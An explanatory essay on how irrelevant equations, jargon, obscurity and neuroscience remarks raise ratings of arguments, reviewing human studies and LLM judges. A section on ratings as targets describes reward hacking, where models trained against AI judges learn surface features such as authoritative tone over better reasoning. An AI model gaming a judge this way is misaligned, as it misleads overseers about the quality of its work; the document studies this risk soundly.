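# How equations, jargon and obscure prose raise the judged quality of arguments

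## Surface features and the quality of an argument

People judge an argument by how it looks as well as by whether it works. Psychologists have studied this by adding things to a text that are irrelevant to its reasoning, such as a meaningless equation in a research abstract or a remark about the brain in a psychological explanation, and asking readers to rate the result. Some experiments found that the additions raised ratings, while others found no effect or lower ratings. More recently, computer scientists have run similar tests on language models, because developers now use them to grade text and train other models on the grades. The question matters especially in philosophy, where readers can usually check a conclusion only by judging the argument for it.

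### An argument with an idle line

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a short argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Now take a second version, identical except for one extra line after the first premise:

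> Let *B* be the set of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, with |*B*| = *n* and *n* ≥ 1.

The line is true, since Dahlia has at least the belief about Bertie, but it adds nothing to the argument. Neither *B* nor *n* appears again, and the conclusion follows from the same two premises as before.

A judge should give both versions the same verdict. The argument is valid (if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too), but it does not achieve its aim. One critique in the dataset, which all three of its expert raters scored at 0.95 or higher out of 1, explains why. The inference works only if the premise about Dahlia's beliefs includes the claim that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the premises are not purely factual. The set *B* does not fix this. A strict judge might mark the second version slightly lower for clutter, but no judge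 has a reason to mark it higher.

Other notation could help here. We can write the premise about Dahlia's beliefs as ∀*p* (Dahlia believes *p* → *p*), or "for every proposition *p*, if Dahlia believes *p*, then *p*". This makes it easier to see that *p* covers moral propositions as well as factual ones, which is how moral content enters the argument.

*Formalism* here means equations, logical notation or formal models in a text, whether or not the argument needs them. *Jargon* is specialist vocabulary used where ordinary words would say the same thing. *Obscurity* is writing whose meaning a competent reader cannot settle after careful reading. A text can have one of these features without the others. A dense proof is full of formalism, but if it is rigorous it would generally get the top mark for clarity under Cooper and colleagues' scoring guide, because a reader who puts in the effort can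 pin down what it means. "Dahlia's doxastic states are uniformly veridical" is jargon, but a reader can work out what it means with a dictionary. "Dahlia's believing is the place where the ought arrives" has no technical words but is obscure, because it's hard to know what would count against it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote about that last kind of sentence in *Deeper into Bullshit*, and thought an honest and conscientious writer could produce it. According to Prospect, Harry Frankfurt, whose essay "On Bullshit" Cohen was answering, objected that Cohen never said what counts as "clear". The objection has some force against any definition of obscurity, including the one above, which relies on the words "competent" and "careful". One workable check is to ask several competent readers to paraphrase the sentence and see whether their paraphrases agree.

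*Irrelevant content* is material that an editor could delete without weakening any inference in the text. To apply this deletion test, an editor removes a passage and checks whether any step from the premises to the conclusion has lost support. Removing the line about *n* weakens no step, but the argument fails without the premise that Dahlia's beliefs are true.

If a text states a premise in words and then in symbols, either statement can be removed, but not both, so the test has to be applied to one passage at a time. A passage that fails the test can still be useful. The symbolic version of Dahlia's premise adds no inferential support once the English sentence is there, but it may help a reader find the flaw. Cooper and colleagues use a narrower category, "dead weight", which excludes anything that clarifies a point, as well as bad arguments and ordinary wordiness. The line about *n* is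 dead weight even by their definition, and additions like it make the cleanest experiments.

### When notation is evidence of quality

A reader who gives an argument some credit for its notation may be reasonable to do so. Learning to write formal arguments takes years, and people who have done it may well be more careful than people who haven't. Formalizing can also improve the argument itself. Hansson (2009), in *Formalization*, describes formal representation as an idealization, a deliberate simplification for the sake of clarity. A writer who simplifies deliberately has to decide what the argument depends on.

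A hypothetical example shows how informative notation could be. Suppose an editor has 100 papers, half of them sound, and that 60 percent of the sound papers and 20 percent of the unsound ones contain notation. Then 30 sound papers and 10 unsound ones contain notation. An editor who knows only that a paper contains notation should therefore think it 75 percent likely to be sound, up from 50 percent without that information.

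Most of that value should disappear once the editor has checked the argument, because the assessment already includes credit for anything the notation contributed. Few readers check everything, so a little weight on the cue may be reasonable even after a careful reading. The cue also depends on unsound papers containing notation less often than sound ones. When any writer can get a plausible equation from a language model in seconds, the 20 percent rises toward 60, and the editor's 75 percent falls toward 50.

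Formalism can also mislead when the writer uses it sincerely. The blog post *is logic overrated* (2008) raises the worry that manipulating symbols too easily replaces careful thought. Its best-known example is an argument for God's existence in S5, a system of logic for possibility and necessity. Every formal step may be correct even though the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what the symbols mean, so the hard philosophical work lies in interpretation. Hansson (2014), in *Formalization in Philosophy*, wants to revive formal methods but criticizes the "enigmatic style" common in philosophical logic and asks for open discussion of how the models relate to the philosophy. The deletion test will not catch misinterpreted symbols, because the notation does support inferences, though they may be about something other than the question.

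### Why philosophy has no answer key

If a mathematician hides a gap in a proof behind impressive notation, a person or program checking the proof step by step is likely to find it. Most philosophers face no comparable check. Cooper and colleagues use the term *conceptual questions* for questions that have no realistically accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. Examples include questions about free will, consciousness and most of ethics, but not whether a given chemical causes cancer. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from a similar view of philosophy as what people do when they face questions they have no other established method for answering.

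A grader cannot look up the answers to many philosophical questions, even if true answers exist, because philosophers disagree about them. David Chalmers compared two lists of problems in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). Of the 23 problems David Hilbert set for mathematics in 1900, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven by 2014. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Chalmers also drew on a 2009 survey that put 30 questions to professional philosophers. On 23 of them, the most popular answer had less than 60 percent support.

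So graders have to judge the argument in place of the answer. Cooper and colleagues think this is reasonable because arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare, is that it breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. Without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, a reader can see that this objection is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the view only for finite cases.

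Judgments of quality then depend heavily on surface features. A physicist who is too fond of elegant equations will eventually have to test them by experiment, but philosophers rarely get that kind of correction. Specialization probably makes things worse. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers have split the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, as if they meant to rely on each other's findings, even though doubts persist about taking anyone's word on a philosophical question. As questions get more technical, fewer readers can check the work, and it becomes more tempting to judge it by appearances.

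### Ratings as targets

A rating of an argument is a *proxy*, something measurable that people use in place of what they care about, here the argument's soundness. *Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize for the measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one form of the problem with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Although height correlates with ability, the tallest people available are not the best players.

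An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scores responses from 1 to 5 on whether the reasoning supports the recommendation, under instructions not to reward or penalize the stance. Such an instruction guards against bias toward certain conclusions but would not by itself prevent bias toward a certain style.

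Developers train a *reward model* on preference data, typically people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can score new texts. In *RLHF*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train a language model to produce text that people, or the reward model in their place, rate highly. Some developers let an AI judge supply the preferences instead, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the new model then inherits the judge's blind spots. They also give a reason to expect surface features to spread. An authoritative tone or neat formatting is easier to produce than better reasoning, so if both raise the score, training will push toward the easier one.

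In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human philosophers grade the quality of AI systems' reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The resulting systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people, and then AIs, being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write. If the first graders favored unnecessary notation, they could pass that preference on to later systems.

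### How to measure the effect of one feature

To find such a soft spot, an experimenter needs a *minimal pair*, two versions of a text that differ only in the feature under test. The two versions of the Dahlia argument are an example. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) express the idea as a formula. Let *x* be a question with an answer, *s*(*x*) the judge's score from 1 to 10, and *T* an edit that preserves the answer's facts and logical structure. For an unbiased judge, E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)], where E stands for the average, and any systematic difference between the two sides is bias.

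Real pairs seldom differ only in the feature being tested. The line about *n* makes the Dahlia argument longer as well as more formal, so a careful experimenter would add a third version with a plain sentence of the same length that also adds nothing to the argument. Replacing an ordinary word with a technical one can change the meaning. Xu and colleagues used language models to reword some of their answers and had people check that the rewording hadn't changed the quality.

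In a *within-subjects* design, each reader rates texts both with and without the feature. In a *between-subjects* design, one group rates texts with the feature and another group rates texts without it. A within-subjects design removes the noise caused by some readers being harsher than others, but a reader who sees the same argument twice may notice the difference, guess the purpose and correct for it. A common compromise is to give each reader both conditions on different texts. This problem mostly goes away with an LLM judge, because the experimenter can rate each version in a fresh session, where the model has no memory of the other.

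Studies use different rating scales, so researchers compare them through a *standardized effect*, the difference in mean ratings divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). Xu and colleagues added favorable but empty framing to answers, such as a note claiming careful revision. Averaged over five kinds of framing, scores from the model Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.243 points. With a standard deviation of about 1.5, the standardized effect is 0.243 / 1.5, or 0.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random answer with the framing would outscore a random answer without it about 55 times in 100. Unfavorable framing lowered scores more, by 0.853 points, an effect of 0.58, so an experimenter who tests only favorable framing could miss most of a judge's bias.

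A small experiment can easily miss an effect of 0.16. A between-subjects experiment would need about 600 readers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, so a null result from 50 readers per group is weak evidence that the effect is absent. If every reader instead rates both versions and the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.67, and about 60 readers are enough. Researchers sometimes divide by this smaller standard deviation, which turns the same 0.243 points into an effect of 0.36. Two published effects can therefore differ by a factor of two only because they were calculated with different standard deviations.

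### Four separate claims

The suspicion that formal or obscure writing gets undeserved credit contains four claims:

1. Readers in general rate a text more highly when it contains irrelevant formalism, jargon or obscurity.
2. People who judge philosophy professionally, such as referees, editors and teachers, do this with philosophical texts.
3. Language models do it when they serve as judges or reward models.
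4. Selecting or training for a judge's approval amplifies the bias, so that texts fill up with whatever the judge likes.

Each kind of judge needs separate evidence. If students give extra marks for an equation they cannot read, that is weak evidence about how a logician who can read it would judge the argument. Professional training might remove the bias, or it might add a preference for notation. Language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, which is some reason to expect them to share human biases, though a strong model can also follow an equation that a hurried reader skips.

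Training against a biased judge can amplify the bias, but doesn't necessarily do so. In a legal-reasoning experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026), training raised a reward built on surface features from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. That reward was designed to measure surface features, however, and most judges of arguments presumably respond to the reasoning as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work closer to ordinary practice, in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger model.

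According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting the top-rated items stays useful when extreme values are more common in real quality than in the judge's errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first stops helping and then does harm. Which of these cases applies to philosophical prose is an empirical question. There is reason to test it, because adding a line of notation takes seconds, while improving an argument may take months.

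## A meaningless equation added to research abstracts

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports the experiment closest to the idle line in the Dahlia argument. Eriksson, a mathematician who moved to social science in mid-career, thought his new colleagues sometimes used mathematics mainly to make a paper look impressive. He predicted that this would impress readers trained in the humanities and social sciences but not those trained in mathematics, natural science or technology.

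He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 cents each for about five minutes' work. All reported a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88 percent, a PhD for the rest). Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait. The other described an experiment in which matched pairs of people applied for real jobs, to see how much a criminal record hurt their chances. Half the readers saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second.

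The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave its equation in brackets. The equation set one quantity equal to a difference of three terms, all built from the letters *T*, *f* and *d*. Eriksson had adapted it from a 1984 paper on reaction times, a field where "sequential effects" are the ways a person's response to one stimulus depends on the stimuli just before it. Neither abstract mentions such effects, defines the letters, or describes anything they could reasonably represent. A reader therefore cannot tell what a larger *f* would mean for a turtle hunter or a job applicant, or what observation would show the equation to be wrong.

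For each reader, Eriksson subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. Some readers will prefer the study of job applicants with or without the equation, but each abstract included the equation for half the sample, so such preferences cancel out in the overall average.

### Results by field

The means and standard deviations (SD) in the table are Eriksson's, and the last two columns are calculated from them. A 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. It extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean. For the whole sample, the standard error is 21.0/√200, or about 1.5 points.

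| Field of degree | Readers | Mean advantage | SD | 95% interval | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −5.9 to 3.3 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 | 16.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 | 21.2 | 2.0 to 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 to 22.4 | 0.60 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 | 21.0 | 1.8 to 7.6 | 0.22 |

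The overall effect is small, at 4.7/21.0 or about 0.22, where 21.0 is the SD of the differences between each reader's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 59 readers in 100 would rate the abstract with the equation higher, against 50 if the equation did nothing. Eriksson did not publish the SD of the ratings, so the effect can't be converted exactly for comparison with a between-subjects study. The two SDs would be equal if readers' ratings of the two abstracts correlated at 0.5.

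Eriksson's summary correctly lists medicine among the fields where he did not find the effect, but 16 medical readers are too few to show much. On average they favored the equation, and the interval includes zero, a fair-sized penalty and the 6.6-point preference found in the humanities group. The data fit a preference of that size as well as they fit no effect. If medical readers really did favor the equation by 6.6 points, a sample this small would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

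The difference between the two largest groups is better supported. The equation raised ratings by 7.9 points more among readers from the humanities and social sciences than among readers from mathematics, science and technology, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 14.4. The second group gave the equation no clear bonus or penalty. *Plus Magazine* reported that these scientists "weren't fooled", but a reader who had spotted a nonsensical sentence in an abstract ought to have marked it down. Many of them may have ignored the equation. That makes it worth adding for a writer with a mixed audience, because some readers reward it and the rest don't clearly penalise it.

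The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. So if something protects the scientists, it is probably more specific than familiarity with academic writing. Mathematical skill is the obvious candidate, but Eriksson did not measure it, and he notes that people with science degrees differ from people with education degrees in other ways.

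### What else the sentence added

Eriksson wanted to isolate the effect of meaningless mathematics, but the sentence he added also said that the researchers had built a model. A commenter on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* called "model" the most magical word in science. The abstract with the extra sentence seemed to describe a study that had done more work, and readers may have given credit for that work and ignored the symbols. Eriksson's experiment can't separate these effects because he didn't test a version that announced the model without printing its equation, or one that added a plain sentence about some further analysis.

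Another commenter pointed out that abstracts in some fields promise a surprising result and leave the explanation for the paper. A reader might doubt that anyone could fit a model like that to food sharing, but rate the study higher in case the researchers had. I find this the most serious objection to the experiment, at least as evidence about philosophy. Eriksson's readers had to guess the quality of research they couldn't see, and it was reasonable to take signs of technical ability into account, but someone judging a philosophical argument can usually read the whole argument.

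The experiment also used only one equation and two abstracts, so the result may depend on those texts. Recruits paid 50 cents may skim, which would add noise and might also make them rely more on superficial cues. The blog's author, the linguist Mark Liberman, concluded only that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it, which seems about right.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and published effects in the social sciences often shrink when another team repeats the work. In a closely related experiment, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink gave people a description of a drug, with or without its chemical formula. According to GBH's *just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014), those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for two hours longer. Tal and Wansink also reported that trivial charts were persuasive.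 Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the chart experiment four times with a total of 623 people, and found text with a chart no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand the drug's effect slightly, so it may not have been irrelevant. They did not test the chemical formula. According to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper*, several of Wansink's other papers had been withdrawn by then, but this one had not.

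### Equation-heavy papers attract fewer citations

Biology papers with many equations seem to be cited less, which is not what one might expect if equations impress readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and looked up each paper's citations up to 2011. Each additional equation per page of main text went with 28 percent fewer citations. The reductions compound, so a paper with two additional equations per page would have about 52 percent as many citations (0.72 × 0.72).

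Most of the loss in citations came from readers who don't do theory. Fawcett and Higginson classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model", apart from some common empirical uses. Citations from other papers fell by 35 percent per equation, while citations from theoretical papers did not clearly fall. The 28 percent figure also held among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so readers were not just reacting to the presence of any mathematics.

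They also concluded that equations in an appendix do no harm, and advised authors to consider moving some there. The estimated effect of appendix equations is close to zero, but its interval runs from 35 percent fewer citations to 52 percent more, so it doesn't rule out a penalty as large as the one for equations in the main text.

Biologists objected that the main finding is only a correlation. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, argued that removing the equations might make the same papers unintelligible even to experts, and no better cited. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, suggested that most biologists may be less interested in theory, and pointed out that citation counts can't separate a dislike of equations from a dislike of theoretical content. He also reran the analysis and let the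 effect vary by journal. For *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, the factor of 0.7 per equation became 2.1, meaning citations rose with equation density. His model also lets the effect vary with a paper's length, so an extra equation per page doesn't necessarily double the citations of every paper in the journal.

Physicists are a useful comparison because nearly all of them can read equations. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, examined papers in a leading physics journal and thought the citation counts were too scattered to show that equations reduced citations. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, formally analyzed the same data and found 6 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer and colleagues still thought the data were too noisy to show a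 trend. If the 6 percent drop is real, it is consistent with mathematical training reducing the citation penalty for equations, much as training seemed to reduce the boost in ratings from the meaningless equation in Eriksson's experiment.

A paper with equations can get higher ratings and still be cited less. Eriksson's readers had to give a number, and someone who can't follow an equation can still assume that a serious person wrote it. But a biologist who wants to build on a paper needs to understand it, and can always cite something else. The same reader might rate an equation-heavy paper five points higher as a referee and never use it as a researcher. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), a study of peer-review records, hints at the effect on ratings. It found that papers with more equations got higher scores for their contribution but hardly any higher for novelty, though such papers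 may really have contributed more.

If referees give credit for equations, that could help explain why equation-heavy papers are cited less. A plain paper would have to be better than an equation-heavy one to get published, so, other things being equal, the published equation-heavy papers would be weaker. Fawcett and Higginson studied only published papers, so their data can't rule this out.

### Mathiness

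Few researchers would add a formula about reaction times to a paper on turtle hunting. The mathematics in published work usually means something, and the problem is how it relates to the words around it. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer calls this problem *mathiness*: a mixture of words and symbols so loosely linked that claims can shift from one to the other. He criticizes a model with an input called "location" that has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe. The word sounds meaningful because other economists had given it a precise meaning in models with different equations.

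Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same habit in their own field. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. Lipton and Steinhardt also describe "spurious theorems", which lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims, and Steinhardt gives one of his own as an example.

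Their best-known case is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting the parameters of a neural network during training. Its experiments supported the claim that Adam works well in practice. The paper also included a theorem that Adam converges on a solution when the problem is convex, which roughly means that the quantity to be minimized is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in the wrong valley. In neural network training, that quantity has many valleys and ridges, so even a correct theorem would have given little support to the claim that Adam works well in practice. The proof turned out to be wrong, but this did not weaken the experimental evidence. An editor who applied the deletion test could have cut the theorem from the start.

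A reader good at mathematics would recognize that Eriksson's equation is meaningless, but mathiness can mislead even such a reader. Romer's objection to a paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll gives an example. In their model, growth settles at a positive rate if one makes an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They say that a more plausible economy, in which knowledge starts out limited and new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, is "observationally equivalent". For any fixed arrival rate, however low, growth does eventually approach the same positive rate. But on any fixed date, growth approaches zero as the arrival rate gets lower. Growth has to be measured on some date, so observation would tell the two economies apart. The first calculation is correct, so checking it more carefully would not reveal that "observationally equivalent" is the wrong description of its result.

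Readers may not check the calculations. Romer mentions a proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas that needs α/γ to be less than 1. The same page contains the formula γ = αγ/(γ + δ), where all three quantities are positive. Dividing both sides by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ is greater than 1. Romer regards this as an honest mistake that anyone could make, but it bothers him that colleagues, referees and editors all missed an error that two lines of school algebra would reveal. He worries that readers who have wasted enough time on mathiness will stop working through any mathematics, and then nobody will have a reason to do it carefully. He compares this to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they stop paying for quality and the sellers of good cars leave.

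### What notation does well in an argument

Romer makes this complaint as an admirer of mathematics. He says another pair of economists would have caught a false claim if they had written out a formal argument tied closely to their words. In *More praise of mathematics*, Collins describes a case where a model helped. Biologists had long argued over whether animals could evolve handicaps as honest signals of their quality, and a mathematical model effectively settled that it was plausible. People then found a simple explanation that is fairly easy to put into English. If a signal burdens a weak animal more than a strong one, the two will signal at different levels, and the level shows which is which.

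In philosophy, notation is most useful for making premises explicit and checking whether a conclusion follows from them. One old argument about free will is that God already knows you will go to Paris tomorrow, and if God knows this, you must go, so you are not free to stay at home. The argument sounds convincing, and its flaw is hard to identify until one asks what "must" applies to.

Let *K* stand for "God knows that you will go" and *G* for "you go". Write □ for "necessarily", meaning that what follows holds in every possible situation. On one reading the argument is:

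> □(*K* → *G*)
> *K*
> Therefore, □*G*

The first premise is true, since nobody can know something false, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A case with just two possible situations shows why. In the actual one, you go to Paris and God knows that you will. In the other, you stay at home and God knows that instead. *K* is never true while *G* is false, so the first premise holds, and *K* is true in the actual situation. But you stay at home in the other situation, so □*G* is false.

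On the other reading, the first premise is *K* → □*G*. The argument is then valid, but its first premise is that God's knowledge makes your trip necessary, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The notation also shows how to repair the first version of the argument, which becomes valid if its second premise is changed to □*K*. If *K* holds in every possible situation, and *G* holds wherever *K* does, then *G* holds in every possible situation. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that God's knowledge of your trip is itself necessary, which the original wording left out.

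Every symbol here has a stated meaning and is needed for the argument, and a reader who distrusts the result can test it with the two imagined situations. The English matters just as much. Fawcett and Higginson advise theorists to put more explanation between their equations so that readers can judge the assumptions. If a philosopher printed only the boxes and arrows, many of the people able to assess the extra premise couldn't follow the argument. Defenders of the argument say that God's knowledge lies in the past, which nobody can now change, and that this is all the necessity they need. William of Ockham replied in the fourteenth century that a belief about tomorrow is not wholly a fact about the past, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

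## Irrelevant neuroscience added to psychological explanations

Psychologists have run a larger set of experiments in which readers judge an explanation a few sentences long, with or without a remark about the brain. These readers can see everything they have to judge, whereas Eriksson's had to guess at the quality of research they couldn't see. Deena Weisberg and four colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2008 and called the result the "seductive allure" of neuroscience explanations.

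### One finding, four explanations

Readers in the 2008 experiment learned about psychological findings and rated an explanation of each from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). One finding was the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 percent of people know it, when only 50 percent do.

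The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restates the finding that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Either explanation could include a remark about the brain. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, later used the wording that brain scans indicate the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

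The first group of readers was 81 people with no special training. All of them rated both good and circular explanations, but a given reader saw neuroscience in every explanation or in none. These were their average ratings:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant neuroscience barely changed the ratings of good explanations, but it raised the ratings of circular ones by 0.89 points. That is more than half of the 1.59-point gap between good and circular explanations when neither mentioned the brain.

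Weisberg and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience and 48 neuroscience experts. Like the novices, the students rated circular explanations higher when irrelevant neuroscience was added, and they seemed even more drawn to it than the novices were. The experts did not rate circular explanations higher when it was added, and they rated good explanations lower.

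The remark may not be irrelevant in every version. An editor could cut it from the good explanation without loss, but in the circular one it is the only part that offers a cause. It can't explain why people overestimate how many others know a fact, because frontal lobe circuitry would account equally well for *under*estimating. Still, a novice could reasonably take the word "because" to mean that scientists have found the cause, so some of the 0.89 points may come from trusting the writer. The line about *n* in the Dahlia argument contains no comparable claim for a reader to trust.

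Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* made the simpler objection that the 2008 data don't show neuroscience in particular to be alluring. The experiment compared explanations containing neuroscience with explanations containing nothing in its place, so some other extra sentence might have had the same effect.

### Extra length and technical words

The 2008 explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without. Other researchers had padded the plain explanations to the same length, but the padding could itself have put readers off. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) also trimmed the neuroscience versions to compare long and short explanations of both kinds. They tested 204 students and 177 online workers on four of the original findings.

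Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and extra length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. The two effects were independent, so length does not explain the effect of neuroscience. Both effects were small, with standardized sizes of about 0.13 for neuroscience and 0.12 for length.

These numbers suggest that length contributed to the original result. The 2008 experiment compared long explanations containing neuroscience with short ones that had none, and adding the two effects from 2015 predicts a difference of 0.45 points for that comparison. The difference among the 2008 novices, averaged over good and circular explanations, was about 0.47. Perhaps half of it came from length. But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised ratings, while adding irrelevant social psychology did not. That counts against a simple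 preference for longer text, unless readers disliked the social psychology enough to cancel any benefit from length.

Weisberg and colleagues also tested whether technical words caused the effect. Some readers saw terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", and others saw plain equivalents such as "brain scans" and "visual area". Ratings did not differ between the two versions, and explanations that mentioned the brain were still rated higher than those that didn't, so the effect occurs even without jargon.

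Unfamiliar terms can still make a circular explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A second version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Across topics, such additions raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, a standardized effect of roughly 0.4. When an explanation already described each step between cause and effect, adding jargon made no clear difference, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points.

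Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Readers did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, but by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 for real terms in the preceding experiment. Real jargon may therefore convey some information even to people who don't understand it, although the two experiments used different readers. Readers also took jargon as a sign that the writer was an expert. But they did this for complete explanations as well, where jargon didn't raise satisfaction, so respect for the writer can't be the whole reason.

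If readers assume that someone else has filled the gap in a circular explanation, asking them to fill it themselves should reduce the effect of jargon. In one experiment, people rated a circular explanation, wrote their own, and then rated the original again. Jargon raised the first rating by about 1.1 points and the second by about 0.5.

Neuroscience could raise ratings by impairing readers' ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, or by making explanations more appealing without impairing that ability. A second experiment by Weisberg and colleagues gives some evidence for the latter. They showed people a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good explanation 63.5 percent of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 51.7 percent when only the circular one did, and 72.0 percent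 when both did. If neuroscience impaired judgment, people should have done worse when both explanations mentioned the brain than when neither did, but they did at least as well. The added appeal appeared mainly among the students, since the online workers chose the good explanation about as often when only the circular one mentioned the brain as when neither did.

### Pictures of brains

In a well-known 2008 paper, McCabe and Castel reported that a picture of a brain made scientific claims seem more credible. One article they wrote for the experiment described an invented study, which found that watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe and concluded that watching television could improve people's math. Readers rated such articles higher when they came with a brain image than with a bar chart.

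However, the image and the chart did not contain the same information. The chart gave the total activity in the temporal lobe for each task, while the image also showed that the activity had a similar location and shape in both. The argument is bad, but it relies on the two tasks being similar, and the image gave slightly better evidence of that. Readers could have preferred the image for this evidence rather than because it dazzled them.

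Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had trouble reproducing the effect they wanted to build on, so they ran ten replications with 1,971 people. Participants read a news article about detecting criminals with brain scans, either alone or beside a picture of a brain, then rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. Combining their results with McCabe and Castel's data, the team estimated the picture's effect at 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. McCabe and Castel had estimated it at 0.26.

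One possible reason was that the public had become more skeptical of neuroscience since 2008. To check, Michael and colleagues ran five replications of the experiment with written explanations. In the replications and original data combined, neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. In the five replications alone, the average increase was about 0.34 points, with an interval from roughly 0.20 to 0.48. This is well below the original experiment's 0.89 points but hard to attribute to chance.

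These experiments are not enough to conclude that words about the brain impress people and pictures don't. The news article was already about brain scans, so readers without the picture had still read plenty of neuroscience. The readers' task also differed. In one set of experiments they said whether they agreed with a claim, and in the other they said whether they found an explanation satisfying.

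### Satisfaction without agreement

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, excluding experts. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a text with neuroscience would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a text without it about 57% of the time.

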